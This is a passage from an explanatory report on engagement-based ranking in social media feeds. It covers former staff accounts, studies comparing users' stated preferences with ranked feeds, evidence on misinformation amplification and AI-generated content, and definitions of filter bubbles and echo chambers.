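| Video | P_like | P_comment | P_play | Expected seconds | Score if a second is worth 0.1 | Score if a second is worth 0.01 |
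|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short joke | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 8 | 2.30 | 1.58 |
| Long argument | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 30 | 3.95 | 1.25 |

The long argument wins easily at the higher value and loses at the lower one. The stated goals of retention and time spent suggest that viewing time counted heavily, but the formula itself is consistent with either ranking.

### What former staff told the BBC in 2026

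More than a dozen insiders spoke to the BBC for its investigation. Matt Motyl, who ran ranking experiments at Meta between 2019 and 2023, said that Meta sells more advertisements the longer people stay. A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, had worked on reducing "borderline" posts, which are harmful but legal. He said that a senior vice-president stopped this work for posts that users were engaging with, because Meta was losing ground to TikTok and its share price was down. He said managers were looking for "2%, 3% revenue for the next quarter".

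Motyl also gave the BBC internal research. One study found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on the main Instagram feed, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement 7% more. In another, Facebook researchers observed that content which outrages people gets disproportionate engagement, so "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". A third concluded that the financial incentives the algorithms created for publishers did not appear to match the company's mission.

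Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, and pointed to its safety policies and its spending on them. TikTok called the claims against it fabricated. The internal studies are stronger evidence than the recollections because they record what researchers told the company at the time. They show that staff had described the problem, but not that executives wanted the harm. The Reels figures compare two products with different audiences and formats, so ranking may explain only part of the gap. Tim is anonymous and was partly reporting what others had told him, but his account fits Facebook's earlier reluctance to give up interactions.

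One of the allegations about TikTok has little to do with engagement. A member of its trust and safety team, whom the BBC calls Nick, showed reporters cases in which complaints involving politicians had a higher priority than reports of harm to teenagers. He believed the purpose was to stay on good terms with governments that might regulate or ban the app. TikTok said that dedicated teams handle child safety in parallel, so Nick's queue did not reflect its priorities. A few cases from one team's queue aren't enough to show which account is right. If Nick's is, TikTok was also acting on a commercial interest other than engagement.

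### Sixteen possible objectives

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) gives a fuller list of the objectives a platform might have. Franck is a lawyer and Peitz an economist, both at the University of Mannheim, and their taxonomy covers shops and booking sites as well as feeds. Its benchmark is the recommendation an independent adviser would make, and it lists fifteen objectives that might lead a platform to depart from that. The hypothetical examples in the last column apply the list to Ana's apps.

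| Group | Objectives | Possible example in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice | The fire service's notice comes first because Ana needs it |
| Immediate value | Third-party transaction monetisation; own-offer monetisation; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning | A longer run of videos makes room for two more advertisements |
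| Future value | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway | Posts that link to other websites rank lower, so Ana stays in the habit of starting from the app |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety | Spam ranks lower, or posts that suit the owner's politics rank higher |

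People use "optimising for engagement" loosely to cover at least two objectives, creating advertising space and retaining users. The first brings in revenue immediately and the second over months, and a feed tuned for one may do badly on the other. Franck and Peitz observe in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026) that differences in ranking do not by themselves reveal the mechanism behind them. For example, a platform that demotes outside links may be protecting users from scams, keeping them for its advertisers or weakening a competitor.

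No platform company optimises for engagement alone. Companies also penalise clickbait, filter out spam, and sometimes accept lower engagement. Facebook said that changes it made in late 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos, cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user.

But the reply doesn't establish much, because a score can contain twenty terms and still serve one goal if the company keeps each term only when it helps that goal. A better test is what the company does when engagement conflicts with another aim, and the record on that is mixed. Facebook accepted less viewing time in 2017 but refused to accept fewer interactions in 2020. Dropping the angry emoji is weaker evidence, because it didn't reduce activity. Outsiders could judge such cases more easily if they knew which metrics a company uses to evaluate the people who build its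 feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* proposes that platforms publish them.

### How quality can pay for itself

A company that cares only about engagement may still add a quality signal if it looks far enough ahead. For example, users of one version of a feed might spend 15 hours a month on the app, with 95% of each month's users still there the next month. A second version that ranks clickbait lower might reduce that time by 4%, to 14.4 hours, but keep 95.5% of users from one month to the next.

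The average user remains for 1 ÷ (1 − r) months, where r is the share who stay from one month to the next. Lifetime use is therefore:

version A: 15 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 300 hours

version B: 14.4 ÷ (1 − 0.955) = 320 hours

Version B produces almost 7% more use in the long run, and therefore more advertising space. A one-week test would show only the 4% loss. If two equal groups start on the same day, the group with version B overtakes the other in monthly use in the ninth month and catches up in total hours in the twentieth. The institute's report recommends experiments that exempt some users from a design change for at least 12 months, which in this example is long enough to reveal the change in monthly use.

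Real platforms seem to have found cases like this. Drawing on a workshop with people from industry and universities, Tom Cunningham, Jonathan Stray and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, and that adding quality signals and survey answers can raise it further. A company could therefore use the same signal either to serve its readers or to keep them.

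Retention rewards only the kinds of quality that users notice. Ana can tell within a minute that a video doesn't match its title, and after enough disappointments she may delete the app. If a figure in the newspaper's budget report is wrong, she will probably never find out, so the mistake gives her no reason to leave.

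## Do people want what engagement ranking shows them?

Ranking by engagement uses people's behaviour as a guide to what they want. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on Twitter, now X, by asking people about the posts the software picked for them. In the most detailed test, users liked the engagement-ranked feed very slightly more than a chronological one, but liked its political posts less.

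### Why longer visits can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has just finished a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach.

Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a visit:

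- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value system 2 would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which then moves on to the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The expected length and net value of a visit are:

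items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the period when system 2 is still interested. The second covers the items the user views after system 2 loses interest, each of which provides no benefit and lowers the net value by W. System 2 foresees this, so the user doesn't open the app if the net value would be negative.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. The table shows what happens when a platform changes its content in different ways.

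| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the visit from 10 items to 14, but one raises its value to the user to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell these changes apart. If the platform can vary only moreishness, viewing peaks at 15 items, when p is 5/6 and the visit's value to the user is zero. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit abruptly.

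The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, so the failure doesn't depend on advertising. Retention may also be a limited measure of quality, because in the model a user keeps returning as long as each visit is worth slightly more than the alternative.

In the model, when more gripping content is also more valuable, more engagement helps the user up to a point and harms them beyond it. The model assumes that users can correctly predict how much an average visit will be worth to them. It shows that engagement can rise while the value to the user falls, but finding out how often this happens requires data.

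### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. In February 2023, a browser extension recorded the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order, without advertisements.

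People could take part up to four times, and Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint reports 1,730 usable responses. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds. For each post, participants judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If they considered a post political, they also judged whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

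The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 | not reported |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

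These effects are measured against the spread of participants' average scores on the chronological feed. Averages over ten posts vary less than single posts do, so the effects look larger than they would if measured against the spread of single posts. Percentages are easier to interpret. In Milli and colleagues' earlier version for the Knight First Amendment Institute, 52% of political posts in the chronological feed already expressed anger, compared with 62% of those that Twitter's ranking chose. For hostility to opponents, the figures were 38% and 46%.

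The team had predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms tune their feeds to bring people back. Readers did feel slightly happier (by 0.12 standard deviations), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. They felt worse about their political opponents too (by 0.17 standard deviations), though this was a reaction to posts they had just read and isn't evidence of a lasting change of opinion.

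Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, a clear preference by that measure. But in their own ratings, users barely preferred the ranked feed overall, and they preferred the chronological feed's political posts. This may be partly because engagement ranking raised the share of political posts from the reader's opponents from 11% to 16%, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%.

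The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and about three in ten attempts to take part produced no usable response. Participants also had to consider every post, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. Milli and colleagues did check the judgements about the posts' content against labels from the language model GPT-4, which led to the same overall findings. The chronological baseline is also flawed, because Twitter's earlier recommendations had influenced whom people followed.

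### Ranking by the answers instead

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each of the roughly 20 posts a participant had rated as 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less hostility between political camps.

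Nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So participants asked for less hostility towards people like themselves. The feed also became less partisan, mainly because it dropped opponents' posts. Participants' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

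The increase in posts from the reader's own side may be avoidable. Many posts had equal scores, and the simulation broke ties at random. When the team instead ranked hostile posts lower in each tie, hostility fell much further and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise. The simulation may also have had few civil posts from opponents to promote, because it chose from only 20 posts, half of them picked by engagement ranking. A platform can choose from a far larger pool.

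### Young adults as editors

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) is a small study of Americans aged 18 to 24 who use social media for news. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but had not engaged more with high-quality sources while scrolling.

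Twenty of the participants then did an hour-long interview, in which each built a feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Most put trustworthy sources and a mix of viewpoints near the top. One called the engagement-ranked version a "war zone", and the feeds participants built resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did.

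These interviews can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out the four people who hadn't shown one. The engagement feed also only roughly approximated a real one, since it ranked posts by everyone's reactions without personalising the results. And people may recommend political balance to others more readily than they choose it for themselves. The participants' feeds, chosen for someone else, were as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked one, whereas Milli and colleagues' participants, who rated posts for themselves, favoured their own side.

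Four of the 20 people built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two had chosen to think like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up picking attention-grabbing posts.

### X's feed and its users' values

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that X promotes divisive posts, especially to Democrats. Gault (2026) wrote in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that the algorithm learns what people hate and shows them more of it. The reports are based on *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which makes a narrower comparison between the values posts express and the values users say they hold. A post can conflict with someone's values without being divisive.

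The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, and a browser extension collected their feeds. A language model labelled the values in each post. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed, and compared the result with each person's own priorities. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means identical priorities, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite ones.

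| Compared with users' stated values | Overall | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by the accounts they follow | 0.30 | no party difference | no party difference |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | not reported | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | not reported | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | not reported | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts from those accounts that fit those values less well. In a second, preregistered study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Misalignment is therefore well supported for Democrats, while the correlation for Republicans is close to zero, whether positive or negative.

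Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the cause. People sometimes reply in order to argue, and X's 2023 weights were much higher for replies than for likes. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts would therefore cause the system to show more of them. This fits the correlations, but the evidence is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would mean about 65 replies among the team's 961 labelled reactions from 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

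In the study, likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched users' values, and only replies did not follow this pattern. Some accounts of the study claim more than its data support. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), for example, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The party gap may have another explanation. X's ranking favoured posts expressing tradition, rule-following and security over posts expressing care for others, and that general tilt could suit Republicans better whatever anyone replied to. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) offers some support for this. In that audit, 1,120 automated accounts used X during the 2024 US election campaign, and the ranked feed amplified right-leaning content for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. The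 audit also measured toxic posts directly, which is closer to what the headlines described. Compared with the chronological feed, ranking increased toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts and had no significant effect for right-leaning ones. But automated accounts can't show what real users would have wanted.

Both sets of data are from 2024, and X has rebuilt its ranker since. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company changed the algorithm after the findings came out and cut recommendations of rage-inducing posts by an order of magnitude, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026). The report includes no data to support this.

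### How far to trust what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over survey answers, partly because the answers may not predict what people do. Asking people about their "ideal" feed also invites idealised answers, and a question's wording can fail to capture whether a post was useful. Ana needed the fire service's notice about her windows, but she might well say no if a survey asked whether she wanted more posts like it.

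In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one model to predict which news articles a person actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They then tested the models' recommendations on 6,488 new participants. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models' recommendations differed. Most ratings used a seven-point scale.

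| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People got more enjoyment from articles they actually wanted to read, but felt better off after reading the kind they ideally wanted. A feed that followed only ideals would therefore lose some enjoyment, which is a real benefit. The higher intention to return is encouraging for companies, but it was also self-reported, after a single article.

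Overriding behaviour can also be paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is the real one, and someone who wants to watch jokes after a long shift may reasonably disagree. Khambatta and colleagues reply that their system follows each person's own ideals, so nobody else has to decide what is good for them. That answers the objection best when users can see and change the settings, and less well when a company infers their ideals from their clicks, as the experiment's models did from people's interactions with other articles.

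Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that ranking systems are best at learning people's fast, emotional reactions because those are the easiest to predict. But the likes and reposts in Epstein and colleagues' data matched people's stated values fairly well, and Milli and colleagues don't recommend discarding engagement data. If larger samples confirm that replies are the exception, a platform could bring its feed closer to its users' values by giving replies less weight, without surveying anyone.

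## Does engagement ranking favour inaccurate news?

False news can spread widely because people share it, because ranking gives it extra exposure, or because publishers produce more of whatever gets attention. There is good evidence that people share false stories more readily than true ones. The evidence on ranking is mixed, partly because the feeds researchers can study rarely rank by engagement alone.

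### False stories spread before Twitter ranked its feed

In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) tracked how stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They found that false stories travelled farther, faster and more broadly than true ones in every category, especially politics. People were 70% more likely to retweet false stories, controlling for other factors. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at the same rate, so the difference came from human users. False stories were also more novel. Replies to them expressed fear, disgust and surprise, while replies to true stories expressed anticipation, sadness, joy and trust.

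A difference of that size compounds. Suppose every post reaches 100 followers and 0.5% of them retweet a true story. Each sharer then produces 0.5 further sharers on average. If people are 70% more likely to retweet a false story, each sharer produces 0.85. The expected totals are:

true story: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 sharers

false story: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 6.7 sharers

In the example, the false story spreads more than three times as far even though nothing ranks the posts. Twitter's main feed was also chronological for most of the period studied, until March 2016. The findings are therefore mainly about what people share, and can't show whether ranking later made the difference larger or smaller.

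Dujeancourt and Garz (2024), in *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news*, examined Twitter's switch to ranking. They compared German newspapers' tweets with their Facebook posts, which the switch did not affect. Within 30 days, likes on the tweets rose by 20% and retweets by 15%, with the largest gains for outlets and topics that were already popular. Engagement also rose more for sensationalist posts than for quality news. Ranking therefore changed which stories got attention, but sensationalist stories are not necessarily inaccurate.

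### How quick reactions can replace thoughtful ones

In September 2026 Li and Gao proposed a mechanism through which ranking could help unreliable sources. They distinguish reactions that take one click, often without reading, such as likes and reposts, from those that require writing something, such as replies and quote posts. X's weighted sum makes the two kinds interchangeable at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility". Under the 2023 weights, 27 percentage points of like probability add as much to a post's score as one point of reply probability, even if the predicted chance of a reply is close to zero.

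A post can therefore rank high on quick reactions alone. If posts from unreliable sources attract mostly quick reactions, a weighted sum gives them more exposure than a rule that requires some thoughtful ones would. Li and Gao prove that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum. Changing the weights changes the rates, but it can't make the value of a like depend on whether the model also predicts replies.

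Their data are 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They labelled posts as low- or high-credibility if they linked to a website on one of two lists, and compared posts with the same total engagement. Excluding likes, which averaged about eight per post in both groups, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement of low-credibility posts and 46.4% of that of high-credibility posts. The two groups were closer in average counts than in these percentages. Low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while high-credibility posts averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts.

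In these data, low-credibility posts received only about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones, although the paper's title implies that misinformation propagates faster. The argument supports the narrower claim that low-credibility posts would have received even fewer impressions under a different formula.

### Simulating a different formula

Outsiders can't change X's formula, so Li and Gao built a simulation. Their ranker predicts four reactions from 18 features, whereas X's used several thousand. They took 2,500 posts from each group, gave each post exposure according to its score, and let simulated users respond. The alternative that worked best multiplies the ordinary score by a "gate":

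gated score = S × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(T − θ)/k))

S is the ordinary score, and T is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. θ is the threshold, and k determines how sharply the gate opens. The multiplier is close to 0 when T is far below θ, exactly one half when T equals θ, and close to 1 when T is far above θ. The table applies the gate to four invented posts, with θ at 0.2 and k at 0.05. It uses the 2023 weights and ignores quotes. The last two posts are the candidates for a place in Ana's feed from the earlier example.

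| Post | Like probability | Repost probability | Reply probability | Ordinary score | Part from replies | Multiplier | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a hoax | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.4175 | 0.0675 | 0.066 | 0.028 |
| Careful report | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.4175 | 0.3375 | 0.940 | 0.392 |
| Budget report | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Angry post | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.2295 | 0.2025 | 0.512 | 0.118 |

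The hoax and the careful report start with equal scores, and the gate separates them as intended. But the angry post about the mayor's expenses gets most of its score from replies, so the gate widens its lead over the budget report from 2.4 times the score to about 24 times. The gate helps only if replies are a sign of thought. Epstein and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt this, because people's likes and reposts on X matched their stated values but their replies did not.

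In the simulation, the gate reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to high-credibility ones by 37.8 views per post. A post with the median score gets about 101 views. Two other formulas that also required thoughtful reactions reduced relative exposure by 16.1 and 2.6 views per post. The effect had the same direction in all 46 variations of the set-up that Li and Gao tried. At the stricter thresholds, low-credibility posts' share of all exposure fell by about 8%, and expected engagement per view rose.

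Re-weighting did much worse than the gate. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74.3% moved exposure towards low-credibility posts, and only 1.0% achieved at least half of the gate's effect. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no significant difference.

However, two of the results cast doubt on the explanation. A score that ignored likes and reposts achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect, but it should have achieved most of it if the main problem were likes standing in for replies. Li and Gao also tested a placebo gate that required quick reactions instead of thoughtful ones. Its effect was 12.1 views smaller than the real gate's, which implies a reduction of about 25.7 views, or two-thirds of the full effect. They emphasise that the two gates demote opposite types of post. Even so, much of the benefit seems to come from penalising posts that the model predicts will draw little engagement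 of any kind, and posts from unreliable sources are more often in this group.

The labels also limit what the simulation can show about accuracy. They depend on the source, so a true story on a hoax site counts as low-credibility and a false one in a reputable newspaper counts as high-credibility. About 98% of the posts have no label. When Li and Gao checked individual claims, the gate did not help. A language model rated 400 of the labelled posts, and the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. Li and Gao also looked at 851 posts with Community Notes, which are corrections written by X's users. Nearly all the notes called the post misleading. These posts relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without a note, so the gate would demote them slightly less too. Adding a classifier that reads the text did push misleading posts down, which suggests that a ranking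 system needs information about the claims. The simulation also keeps the ranker and its users fixed, so it can't show how people or publishers would adapt.

### What audits of live feeds found

*Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (Corsi, 2023) analysed about 2.7 million posts on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. Posts linking to low-credibility sites got significantly more impressions than other posts with similar engagement and follower numbers. The advantage was larger for toxic posts and those with a right-leaning bias. Li and Gao's lower figure for low-credibility posts is a raw average, not adjusted for authors' follower numbers, so both findings can be right. Corsi had no chronological feed for comparison, and impressions can also come from searches and profile visits.

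*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with real users that did have that baseline. In late 2023, 243 people installed a browser extension that gave them a week of X's ranked feed and a week of the chronological one, in random order. The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would show less reliable news. The difference in reliability was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes the ranked feed's news as "slightly more reliable". The effect on quantity was clearer. In the ranked week, 0.94% of the posts people saw linked to a news site, compared with 3.26% in the chronological week. Conservatives saw less reliable news than others in both weeks, probably because of whom they follow. As in Li and Gao's corpus, the ratings apply to websites, so the study did not count false claims in posts without links.

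When Meta switched some users to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of what they saw that came from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). But Meta's ranked feeds already included signals of quality, so ranking by engagement alone could still favour untrustworthy sources. Suppose that 5 in every 100 posts in a chronological feed come from such sources. Ranking by engagement alone might raise that to 7, and demoting poor sources might then cut it to 3. The chronological feed would then contain two-thirds more posts from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed, even though ranking by engagement had increased the number.

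The same paper gives some support for that reading. In 2019 an internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. Several participants in the workshop behind the paper said the relationship was stronger for political or health-related posts. In 2021 Facebook stopped boosting political posts based on their predicted comments and shares. Ranking by engagement alone therefore seems to favour low-quality sources, at least on Facebook, but quality signals can more than offset the effect.

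### The "misinformation premium"

The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners measured misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). Fact-checkers judged random samples of posts from October 2025 on five disputed topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine. Posts with more views were more likely to be selected. About 25% of the TikTok sample was false or misleading, compared with 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. Half of the search terms used to find posts were ambiguous or typical of misleading posts, so these figures don't describe whole feeds.

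The report also compares credible sources with accounts that repeatedly post falsehoods. A third group contains accounts that fit neither description, many of which mainly post opinion. The table gives average interactions per post per 1,000 followers.

| Platform | Credible accounts | Low-credibility accounts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| X | 1.26 | 11.9 | 18.1 |
| Facebook | 0.62 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
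| Instagram | 4.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 |
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27.0 | 38.2 |
| LinkedIn | 1.6 | 2.2 | 9.6 |

Low-credibility accounts get more interactions per follower than credible ones, an advantage Science Feedback calls a "misinformation premium". It persists among accounts of similar size, though it isn't statistically significant on LinkedIn. Science Feedback treats the premium as an indicator of algorithmic amplification, as it did in *SIMODS Report 1* (2025). But interactions per follower can't separate the effect of ranking from users' own choices. If two posts reach the same people and one provokes more replies, that post will show a premium even in a purely chronological feed.

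On X, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, the accounts in neither group (third column) drew more interactions than the low-credibility ones, so part of the premium there may reflect how few reactions professional news gets, however accurate its competitors are. Follower growth shows no consistent pattern either. Low-credibility accounts grew faster than credible ones on X (1.4% a month against 0.4%) but more slowly on TikTok (1.6% against 4.3%).

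### What publishers make in response

Ranking could also reduce accuracy indirectly, if publishers change their output to suit it. Researchers followed the Facebook and Twitter posts of 37 established German news outlets for 54 months to see how they behaved after algorithm changes. Most used clickbait rarely, and a few used it more heavily. User interaction rose with clickbait up to a point and then fell, and the outlets gradually converged on a common level. Dujeancourt and Garz found that ranking had increased the rewards for sensationalism, but the German outlets apparently had reason to limit it.

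Publishers without a reputation to protect face different incentives. The workshop paper describes operators in Kosovo and Macedonia whose main tactic was copying and reposting material that had already drawn high engagement. Platforms also pay some unreliable sources directly. Science Feedback examined accounts that met the public thresholds for a share of advertising revenue. On YouTube, it found signs of payment for 81% of low-credibility channels and 90% of credible ones. On Facebook, the figures were 22% and 51%.

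### AI-generated posts and video

Generative AI makes it cheap to produce many versions of a post and see which ones the ranking promotes. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) cites the news site 404 Media, which describes this as a brute-force attack on the platforms' algorithms. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate that specialised services will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos this year, though many may never appear in a feed. On the web as a whole, about one in four pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

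Authors have some incentive to use AI writing tools. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts drew 1.5% more engagement. Longer text, fewer links and more requests for comments or shares accounted for nearly all of the difference. Authors whose use of AI rose also posted 10.7% more often. The study is observational and isn't about news, but fewer links would make a news post harder to check.

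The most widely reported measurements of what feeds show come from Kapwing, a company that sells AI video tools. It uses "AI slop" to mean "carelessly produced, low-quality content" that people generate automatically to gain views or influence opinion. Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 21% of the first 500 Shorts were AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. In June 2026 it reported that 59% of the first 500 videos TikTok recommended to a single new account were slop. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, links that figure to a study of 10,742 videos, but PCWPlus' *A TikTok nagyrészt AI szemetet lapátol az új felhasználók elé* explains that those videos were a separate sample from 20 popular categories.

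One account can't represent all new users, and someone with a viewing history may see a very different mix. The tests also don't show that ranking favours slop, because they don't compare slop's share of recommendations with its share of uploads.

Science Feedback found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the false or misleading posts it identified on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. Most of these posts were about health. Across all platforms, only 16.5% carried a visible label. In one YouTube video, an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro" in a white coat said that honey raises testosterone, a claim no solid evidence in humans supports. The video had 61,700 views, and the channel was earning money from YouTube.

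Stan (2026) reports in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* that AI-generated channels are also drawing large audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-leaning states. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube has removed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and is testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. Some people who make their own videos but never appear on camera complain that the crackdown penalises them too.

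## Do recommendations lead viewers to narrower or more extreme videos?

Recommendations can narrow what people see within a few hundred videos. The evidence that they push people towards more extreme material is weaker. The YouTube study that best separates recommendations from viewers' own choices found that recommendations were, on average, more moderate than what partisan viewers chose for themselves. But this average is weak evidence about the few viewers whom a narrow feed could harm most.

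### Three separate claims

"Filter bubble", "echo chamber" and "rabbit hole" stand for different claims, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose that after the plant fire, Ana watches the video of the man in the car who says the authorities are hiding something.

| Claim | What would happen to Ana | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubble | The platform stops showing her broadcasters' reports, though she never asked it to | Her feed has fewer sources or viewpoints with personalisation than without it |
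| Echo chamber | She subscribes to five channels that agree with the man | Her own searches and subscriptions account for the narrowness |
| Rabbit hole | The recommendations progress from a local cover-up to a worldwide plot | Recommendations grow steadily more similar or extreme as she watches, beyond what she would have chosen anyway |

The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011. In *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, Whittaker, Looney and colleagues (2021) adopt a distinction between filter bubbles, which platforms select for people, and echo chambers, which people select for themselves. They add that video recommendations fit neither category neatly, because viewers choose from a list the platform has selected.

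A narrow feed is also different from an extreme one. A feed that shows only bread recipes is very narrow but harmless. Even if a feed becomes more extreme, that doesn't prove the viewer's opinions have changed.

### A test of YouTube in early 2019

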